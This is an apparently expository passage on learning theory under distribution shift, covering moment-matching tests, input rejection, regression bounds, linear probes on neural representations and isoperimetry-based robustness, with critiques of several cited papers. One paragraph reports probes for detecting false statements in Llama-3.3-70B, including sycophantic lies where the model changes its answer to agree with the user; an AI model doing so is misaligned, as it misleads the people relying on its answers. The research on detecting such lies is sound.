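Adding a threshold makes the problem harder. Such a classifier, called a halfspace, gives the label +1 when ⟨w,x⟩ ≥ θ, where w has unit length. If θ is large, practically all source examples have the label −1 and contain no information about w. The learner can then only predict −1 everywhere, which fails if many target inputs lie beyond the threshold. To rule this out, the learner averages every product of up to k features, repeats included, over the target sample and compares each average with the known value for a standard normal vector. It rejects if any average differs from that value by more than a small tolerance Δ.

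If the sample passes, few of its inputs can lie beyond the threshold, whatever the direction of w:

1. For even k, Markov's inequality applied to the k-th power shows that the proportion with ⟨w,x⟩ ≥ θ is at most the average of ⟨w,x⟩ᵏ divided by θᵏ.
2. Expanding ⟨w,x⟩ᵏ gives dᵏ products of features, each with a coefficient of at most 1 in size. The average is therefore within dᵏΔ of its value for a normal vector, which is at most k^(k/2).
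3. If Δ is small enough, the proportion is at most about (k/θ²)^(k/2). The source labels are almost all the same only if θ² is a large multiple of ln(1/ε), so setting k to a smaller multiple of ln(1/ε) makes this less than ε.

Standard sampling bounds extend the conclusion from the sample to the whole target. Rare extreme values make any test for subgaussian tails unreliable, but they matter little here because they affect only a tiny proportion of the labels.

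The table shows the effect for 100 features and a threshold of θ = 5, assuming that the moments match exactly. A standard normal score exceeds this threshold with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

| Moments matched up to order | Target inputs beyond the threshold | Averages to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 4% | 5,150 |
| 4 | at most 0.48% | 4.6 million |
| 6 | at most 0.096% | 1.7 billion |
| 10 | at most 0.0097% | 4.7 × 10¹³ |

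If both labels are common in the source, the learner can recover w and θ and use the check on uncertain labels instead. The combined algorithm needs d^(O(log 1/ε)) time and samples. Matching moments alone, without recovering the weights, would take time of order at least d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### Rejecting single inputs

Completeness only requires a learner to accept when the target is distributed exactly like the source, which never happens in practice. A learner that rejects after the slightest change therefore satisfies the definition but is useless. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that rejects individual inputs instead of the whole target, and a version that accepts any target close to the source in total variation distance.

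Their algorithm first learns a classifier, then looks for a polynomial of the features that is much larger on target inputs than on source inputs with the same predicted label. It rejects the inputs on which this polynomial exceeds a cutoff and repeats the search. Each round removes a larger share of the target than of the source, so the algorithm rejects few source inputs. If the source inputs have a log-concave distribution and the allowed error and rejection rate are constants, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d for any fixed number of halfspaces.

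The assumption on the source is necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without it, rejecting a whole target is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. When a learner rejects a target, its decision separates source data from target data, and they turn this into a rule for single inputs. So an efficient test for halfspaces under arbitrary source distributions would also give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas (logical "ors" of "ands"), which researchers had failed to find for decades. This holds even if every input has a substantial margin. The difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target.

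### Regression and noisy labels

For regression with a linear predictor, matching second moments is enough to transfer the error. Let L_P(w) and L_Q(w) be the root-mean-square prediction errors under source and target, and let w′ be the predictor for which their sum is smallest. This smallest sum is called the joint error. The predictions of ŵ and w′ differ by the linear score ⟨ŵ−w′,x⟩, whose mean square depends only on second moments. If the target's second moments are at most 1 + ρ times the source's in every direction, the triangle inequality gives

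L_Q(ŵ) ≤ L_Q(w′) + √(1+ρ)(L_P(ŵ) + L_P(w′)).

In the earlier least-squares example, one feature had a variance of 0.01 in the source and 1 in the target, so 1 + ρ is 100 and a learner should reject.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended this kind of test to neural networks by comparing second moments of nonlinear features. They assume that the source distribution has lighter-than-exponential tails in every direction, but assume nothing about the target inputs. They also require a bound on some moment of the target labels higher than the second, and prove that a condition of this kind is unavoidable. For example, a label of 100,000 that occurs once in a million inputs adds 10,000 to the mean squared error of a predictor that outputs zero there, but it usually won't appear in a sample.

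In classification with noisy labels, the usual guarantee limits the target error to the joint error plus the best possible source error plus ε. If there is no shift and the best classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, this limit is 30% plus ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the separate source error term by training a predictor h that, for every classifier f in the class, disagrees with f on the target at most ε more often than f is wrong on the source. If f is the classifier with the smallest joint error, the target error of h is at most its disagreement with f plus the target error of f. This is at most the joint error plus ε, which is 20% plus ε in the example.

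The new formulation also gives a stronger lower bound on running time. For halfspaces and normal source inputs, Stavropoulos shows that a broad class of algorithms, including most based on gradients or moments, needs at least d^(Ω(1/ε)) time to reach this goal. The best known algorithms take about d^(1/ε²) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

No test on unlabelled inputs can measure the joint error. In the chutney example, every label is reversed but the inputs stay the same, so completeness requires the learner to accept even though the joint error is 1. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan used this kind of reversal to prove that a learner's error guarantee must grow in proportion to the joint error.

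## Do the bounds carry over to linear classifiers on learned representations?

In most modern classifiers, a neural network first turns the input x into a vector f(x), called the representation of x, and a linear classifier then computes the score ⟨w,f(x)⟩. The weights w may come from the network's last layer, or a researcher may fit them afterwards as a probe to find out whether the network encodes some property.

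The theorems for linear scores still hold if we replace x with f(x), but their assumptions then concern the representation. In the stability theorem, ν and σ² must describe the change f(x+δ) − f(x) instead of the shift δ. We can often infer little about this change from the distribution of δ.

### What a network does to a shift

A network can turn zero-mean noise into a systematic shift in the score. Suppose 10,000 features of an input are all zero, and each independently shifts by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. A linear score with weights of 0.01 then has a mean shift of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Now suppose the features first pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature becomes 0 or 0.1, so its mean rises by 0.05. The score therefore rises by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

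A network can also make tails heavier or lighter. If a layer outputs exp(x) for a standard normal x, the output has an infinite MGF, so it isn't subgaussian. If the network instead rescales every representation to length R, the score lies between −R‖w‖ and R‖w‖. Hoeffding's lemma then gives the score a variance proxy of R²‖w‖², even if the raw inputs follow a power law.

The tails of the raw inputs are informative about the tails of the score if f is Lipschitz, meaning ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for some number L and all inputs x and x′. The score then changes at most L‖w‖ times as fast as the input. If the inputs are normal with variance σ² in every direction, the score has variance proxy σ²L²‖w‖², by the classical result used earlier to bound Lipschitz losses.

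However, a subgaussian raw input isn't enough, because that condition covers only linear functions of the input. The earlier mixture of two normal distributions, with variances of 0.5 and 1.5, has a variance proxy of 1.5 in every direction. But with 10,000 features, the length of the input is about 71 for one component and 122 for the other. Length is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, and here its variance is about 670. The output of a network that computes something close to the length would therefore fluctuate far more than the linear theory predicts.

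In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by assuming that every Lipschitz function of the input concentrates. A Lipschitz network f preserves this property, because a Lipschitz function of f(x) is also a Lipschitz function of x. They trained linear classifiers to separate the activations of an image network, ResNet-18, on blue images from its activations on random noise. On test images, histograms of the classifier scores closely matched the normal curves they had predicted from means and covariances. This supports using normal approximations for ordinary error rates, but the histograms contain too few extreme values to check a probability of one in a million.

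The size of L is a practical obstacle. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if each of 12 layers can double a distance, L can be as large as 4,096, and the proxy contains L². The true constant may be much smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness*. They add that self-attention, the central component of language models, isn't Lipschitz in general.

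### When the class means move

An analysis can avoid the network's Lipschitz constant by making assumptions directly about the representations. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) does this for contrastive learning. This method trains a network, without labels, to give similar representations to two examples of the same kind, usually altered copies of one image, and dissimilar representations to examples drawn at random.

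The mean classifier uses the average representation of each class as that class's weight vector. For two classes with source means μ₊ and μ₋, the score is ⟨f(x),μ₊−μ₋⟩. The target means are μ′₊ and μ′₋, and the displacements δ₊ = μ₊ − μ′₊ and δ₋ = μ₋ − μ′₋ each have length at most ε. Replacing the source means with the target means in the weights changes the score by |⟨f(x),δ₊−δ₋⟩|.

If every representation has length at most R, this change is at most 2Rε, because δ₊ − δ₋ has length at most 2ε. A loss that is L-Lipschitz in the score then changes by at most 2RLε, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss, not of the network. If the representations are subgaussian with parameter σ_f, Alvandi and Rezaei give the bound 2εLσ_f√(2/π), which can be much smaller.

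To connect this with training, let U be the average contrastive loss. For each example x, it compares the representations of a second example x⁺ from the same class and an example x⁻ from a random class. A bound on the mean classifier's loss follows in four steps:

1. The contrastive loss for x is ℓ(⟨f(x),f(x⁺)−f(x⁻)⟩), where ℓ is a convex loss such as the hinge loss.
2. By Jensen's inequality, replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with their class means can't raise the average loss.
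3. With some probability τ, both classes are the same, the score is zero and the loss is 1. The average over the other pairs is therefore at most (U − τ)/(1 − τ).
4. Replacing the source means with the target means adds at most L times the average size of ⟨f(x),δ₊−δ₋⟩.

With the norm bound, the mean classifier's loss is at most (U − τ)/(1 − τ) + 2RLε.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Alvandi and Rezaei subtract the last term of their bound instead of adding it. They define this shift term as its largest value over all allowed displacements, but only the value for the actual displacement can be subtracted, and that value may be negative. With U = 0.37, τ = 0.1, R = L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the published formula gives an upper limit of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which is impossible because the loss is never negative. The corrected limit is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. Their extension to several random examples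 per comparison has the same error.

The corrected bound is useful only for small displacements. A classifier that always outputs a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1, and in this example the bound guarantees a lower loss only if ε is below 0.35.

### Which constant belongs in the subgaussian bound?

The factor √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. Other subgaussian variables can have a larger average absolute value for the same σ_f. If we define σ_f through the MGF, a variable with mean zero satisfies E|X| ≤ √Var(X) ≤ σ_f, with equality for a fair ±1 coin, so the right constant is 1.

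Alvandi and Rezaei define σ_f through the tails instead, requiring P(|⟨u,f(x)⟩| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2σ_f²)) for every unit vector u. The average of |⟨u,f(x)⟩| equals the integral of this probability over all positive t. Under the tail condition, the probability can be 1 up to t = 1.18σ_f, which contributes 1.18σ_f to the integral, and larger t contributes at most another 0.60σ_f. The constant can therefore reach 1.78, more than twice the published one.

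Their tail condition also doesn't subtract the mean, which matters most in a mean classifier. Suppose the network rescales every representation to length 1, and the mean of the + class has length 0.9. If the remaining variation is spread evenly over 512 directions, its standard deviation in each is about 0.02, but the tail condition still requires σ_f to be at least 0.72 because it includes the mean.

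If δ₊ − δ₋ has length 2ε and points along μ₊, as it might when a corruption makes the classes less distinct, the score changes by 1.8ε on average. The published formula allows only 1.15ε, so it is false. With the constant 1.78, the formula gives 2.6ε, which is true but weaker than the norm bound of 2ε. Concentration helps only if δ₊ − δ₋ is nearly orthogonal to μ₊. The average change is then below 0.04ε, about 47 times smaller than for a displacement along the mean. As with raw inputs, a variance proxy is of little use unless we first treat the mean separately.

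A target may also contain classes that were absent from pretraining. For such a class, Alvandi and Rezaei find the weighted average of the pretraining means that is closest to the new class's mean, then add a term equal to 2LR times the distance between the two. This term is large if the new class has features that no mixture of the pretraining classes can approximate.

### What the corruption experiment measures

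To test the theory, Alvandi and Rezaei used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of corruption at five severities. They trained a ResNet-34 contrastively on the original photographs and measured how far each corruption moved the class means. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the average displacement. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the pretraining classes with clusters found without labels.

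This supports the idea that displaced class means make a classifier less accurate. It also contradicts the minus sign in the published bound, since larger displacements coincided with worse results. But the experiment doesn't confirm the size of the bound or the constant √(2/π). More severe corruptions may also increase the spread within each class, which could lower accuracy even if the means didn't move.

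The experiment also used a different classifier from the theorem. The theorem applies weights computed from target means to source inputs, whereas the experiment applied weights computed from source means to corrupted inputs. If a corruption moves every class mean by the same vector, δ₊ − δ₋ is zero and the theorem's shift term vanishes, but corrupted inputs can still cross the decision boundary.

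The stability theorem covers the classifier in the experiment more directly. Write w = μ₊ − μ₋ and suppose the two source means have equal length. The average margin on the source is then ‖w‖²/2, and moving a class mean by ε lowers it by at most ε‖w‖. If the target representations within a class have variance proxy σ² around their mean, the probability of an error is at most

exp(−(‖w‖/2 − ε)²/(2σ²)), provided that ε < ‖w‖/2.

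For ‖w‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ with no displacement, 1.1% at ε = 0.2 and 61% at ε = 0.4. The theory therefore suggests that accuracy drops sharply for a single pair of classes, though averaging over classes and corruptions could make the decline roughly linear.

A second test used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The table shows results for mean classifiers estimated from five labelled samples, using representations from a contrastively trained network.

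| Domain | Displacement of class means | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.43 | 77.2% | 30.8% |
| Art paintings | 4.65 | 74.9% | 23.6% |
| Cartoons | 5.50 | 71.7% | 36.7% |
| Sketches | 7.72 | 65.4% | 26.1% |

Alvandi and Rezaei describe a strong inverse correlation between displacement and accuracy. This is true for two classes, but with seven classes the cartoon domain has the second-largest displacement and the highest accuracy. Four domains are too few to confirm or rule out the correlation.

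### When does a probe transfer?

For a probe, we can replace the size of the displacement with the direction in which the two classes differ, which is more informative. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) consider a probe that learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes and then classifies blue ones. Let u_red be the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and define u_blue likewise. The probe's weight vector is u_red scaled to length 1. Let α be the cosine of the angle between u_red and u_blue.

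The average scores of blue squares and blue circles then differ by α‖u_blue‖. If the decision threshold is halfway between them and the scores within each class are normal with standard deviation σ, the error is Φ(−α‖u_blue‖/(2σ)). If the scores are only subgaussian with variance proxy σ², the Chernoff bound shows that the error is at most exp(−α²‖u_blue‖²/(8σ²)) when α is positive. When α is negative, the accuracy is at most the same expression, so this formula gives both the stability theorem and the failure theorem. The table uses ‖u_blue‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1.

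| Cosine α | Error with normal scores | Guarantee with subgaussian scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | at most 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 16% | at most 61% |
| 0 | 50% | none |
| −0.5 | 99.4% | at least 95.6% |

The formula assumes that someone has adjusted the threshold for blue shapes. If colour adds a constant to every score, the old threshold can put all the blue shapes in one class even when α = 1. If squares and circles are equally common, the right threshold is the average score of the blue shapes, which can be computed without labels.

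The ratio α‖u_blue‖/σ is the quantity s that Ying and colleagues used to relate a probe's AUROC to its covariance-weighted cosine with a reference probe trained on the target. If Σ is the covariance within a class and u is the difference between the class means, the best linear probe for the target is Σ⁻¹u. They needed the covariance weighting to cancel the Σ⁻¹, so that the inner product of any probe w with the best one is ⟨w,u⟩, the distance between the average scores of the two classes.

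A reference that uses u itself lacks this property, which fits the drop in R² from 0.98 to 0.79 for difference-of-means probes. R² also fell to 0.83 when Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by the covariance within classes instead of the total covariance, which includes the distance between the classes. With the within-class weighting, the cosine is s/z, where z is the value of s for the best probe and was always above 20 in their data. At s = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 but the cosine is at most 0.1, so the AUROC is almost constant over most of the cosine's range.

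The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so none of these figures would change if all the scores moved by the same amount. A high covariance-weighted cosine therefore predicts good ranking on the target, but it predicts good classification only after the threshold has been checked.

### Which probes fail?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) first reported the R² of 0.98, in a study of probes that detect false statements in the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or logical truth, transferred well to the other four, but they almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

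In another dataset, the model had to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. As in the chutney example, no bound on the movement of the representations would cover this reversal.

But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so the representation did contain a direction that worked for all of them. Training on a single dataset didn't find it. Other directions may work equally well on the source data, in which case that data can't be used to identify the one that transfers. Least squares has the same problem when a feature varies too little to determine its weight.

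*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about linear probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. It reports that these probes can still perform well when researchers train and test them on each distribution separately, but transfer poorly between distributions, especially for long answers. The representations still contain information about correctness, but how they encode it changes between distributions.

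Some probes transfer without retraining. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a language model has mixed up which item in its prompt belongs with which. On all six models, it remained better than the model's own confidence at detecting these errors when the prompts had new vocabulary, new distracting text or a new amount of interference. Each test changed only one of these, so the results don't show that the probe would still work if several changed at once.

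A probe's score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the probe's direction. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a shift lowered one probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The representation may have become worse, or the shifted data may have contained less information about the quantity the probe predicts. Either change would lower the score, so one needs to estimate the best possible score on the shifted data before attributing the drop to the network.

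### How training aligns the directions

If transfer depends on α, it matters what makes the directions in two contexts agree. Yang and colleagues solved this exactly for a linear network trained on two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. Write u_red = a + b and u_blue = a − b, where a is the part of the shape direction that both colours share and b is the part that depends on colour. If a and b are at right angles,

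α = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ = ‖b‖²/‖a‖².

Let ρ_in be this ratio for the raw inputs and ρ_out the ratio for the outputs the network learns to produce. At the end of training, a network with one hidden layer has ρ = √(ρ_in ρ_out). If the shape directions in the raw inputs are at right angles, ρ_in is 1 and a probe on those inputs wouldn't transfer at all. In that case, training raises α to 0.67 if ρ_out = 0.04, and to 1 if ρ_out = 0, as for clean labels that code shape and colour separately.

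Adding hidden layers brings α closer to its value for the outputs, which is 0.92 in the example with ρ_out = 0.04. Three hidden layers give α = 0.84 and nine give 0.90. If training starts from very small weights, α can also come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. How well a probe transfers can therefore depend on when training is stopped.

These solutions assume a symmetric arrangement of the four classes and a last layer that is always optimal for the current representation. Yang and colleagues also analysed infinitely wide networks with nonlinear components and proved that, under the same symmetry, applying a ReLU can't increase the size of α. With a ReLU, even clean labels don't guarantee α = 1 if ρ_in is above 1. For very large ρ_in, the directions at the end of training become opposite, so a probe would be wrong on nearly every input from the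 other context.

They tested a practical consequence of the theory by removing the nonlinearity from one block of a trained network just before reading its representation. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, this raised α for all 18 concepts, each defined by pairs of words in two languages. Probe accuracy in the new context improved or stayed the same for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The theory predicted the direction of the effect, but the choice of nonlinearity evidently explains only a small part of the poor transfer in that model.

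### An accurate probe doesn't imply a linear representation

A representation can support an accurate probe even if most of its variation is unrelated to the property being probed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* using networks with random weights. Given enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function of the input. In a simulation with two underlying variables, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network had about 100 features.

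They therefore also measure the reverse, the share of the representation's variance that is a linear function of the underlying variables. With 1,024 features, this share was about 20% for the untrained network. Training the network to output the two variables raised it to 78%, and adding a penalty on large weights raised it to 99%. The probe's R² was about 1 in all three cases, so it did not distinguish them.

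The image network DINOv3 falls between the extremes. On drawn scenes, a probe recovered the positions of people and animals with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the representation's variance, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the network. Much of the remaining variance can change under a shift, and the probe's accuracy on the source distribution does not limit how much of that change affects the score.

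Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes drawn in one visual style and applied them to scenes with the same layout in another. They used a second version of DINOv3's representation and first subtracted the average representation of each style. When the style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network, so pretraining still gave the probe an advantage in the new style.

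The predictions fared much worse than the correlation. Without rescaling, R² fell as low as −58.8, meaning the squared error was about 60 times that of always predicting the average. After rescaling with half of the target data, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A direction in the representation can therefore stay correlated with the quantity it predicts under a shift, while the size of its scores changes so much that a regression based on them is useless without rescaling.

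### From linear to Lipschitz predictors

If we want guarantees for the whole network and not only its last layer, we need concentration for nonlinear functions of the raw input. The usual assumption is isoperimetry. A distribution on d features satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded L-Lipschitz function g and every t ≥ 0,

P(|g(x) − E[g(x)]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

The factor d appears because inputs are scaled so that a typical one has length about 1. For example, the uniform distribution on the unit sphere satisfies the condition with a constant c that doesn't depend on d. A linear score has L = ‖w‖, so apart from the factor of 2, isoperimetry gives it the same tail bound as a variance proxy of c‖w‖²/d would.

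The distance from an input to the decision boundary is 1-Lipschitz, because moving the input changes that distance by at most the length of the move. We apply the bound to this distance because the classifier's output jumps from −1 to +1 and so isn't Lipschitz. If the inputs of one class satisfy isoperimetry and their average distance to the boundary is S, the proportion of them within r of the boundary is at most 2 exp(−d(S − r)²/(2c)) for any r < S. Even the worst shift of length r can't flip the predicted labels of a larger proportion, since inputs further away stay on the same side of the boundary. With d = 1,000, c = 1 and S = 0.3, a shift of length 0.2 flips at most 1.3% of the predicted labels, and one of length 0.1 flips at most 4 in a billion.

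Without isoperimetry, the average distance guarantees much less. Half the inputs could lie next to the boundary and the other half at a distance of 2S.

### Why stable classifiers need many parameters

Von Berg and colleagues use isoperimetry to show that a classifier needs many parameters to both fit noisy labels and keep a large average distance S to its decision boundary. They consider a finite class of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the class's size and roughly equals the number of parameters. They assume that p is at least n, the number of training examples, and that every classifier in the class is wrong on at least a fraction γ of the population, for example because some labels are random. R* is the smallest population error rate in the class.

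If n is large enough, then with high probability every classifier with a training error of at most R* − γ satisfies

S < the larger of (3K/γ)√(cp/(nd)) and √((8c/d) ln(6K/γ)),

where K is a universal constant. The proof also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and lie in a bounded, connected space, and that the region labelled +1 includes its boundary.

The first term comes from asking how well a stable classifier could fit random labels:

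1. If S is large, few inputs lie near the boundary, so we can replace the classifier's jump with a smooth function whose Lipschitz constant is of order 1/S.
2. By isoperimetry, this function fluctuates by about √(c/d)/S from one input to another.
3. Multiplying its values by n random labels and averaging reduces the fluctuation to about √(c/(nd))/S.
4. The union bound over all the classifiers multiplies this by about √p.

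If the result is small, no stable classifier in the class can fit the noise. When p is close to n, S is at most of order 1/√d. S can be of order 1 only if p is of order nd. A linear classifier has about d parameters, so if it fits noisy labels, its S is at most of order 1/√n however many features it has.

The theorem needs care when the whole population satisfies isoperimetry, because the signed distance to the boundary (positive on one side, negative on the other) then stays within a few multiples of √(c/d) of its mean. A classifier with a much larger S must therefore give nearly all inputs the same label, however many parameters it has. Von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each class, and this case is more relevant to classification. A stable classifier can then give each class its own label except in tiny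 regions around the mislabelled training examples, and those exceptions require the large number of parameters.

In experiments, they trained networks of different widths on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate S, they searched for ever larger perturbations of each input until the predicted label changed. S increased with width and followed a similar trend to test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not. On MNIST, S also increased with width in networks whose components jump between two values and so aren't Lipschitz.

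The experiments show this trend but don't test the threshold of nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, so nd ≈ 154 million, while the largest fully connected network had about 36 million weights. The relevant d could be much smaller if the images lie near a lower-dimensional surface. The search for perturbations can also overestimate S by missing the nearest point where the label changes.

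Von Berg and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't bound the error on a shifted distribution. More parameters make a large S possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a classifier with one. To bound the effect of a shift, we would still need to measure the distances to the boundary and know how far the shift can move an input.
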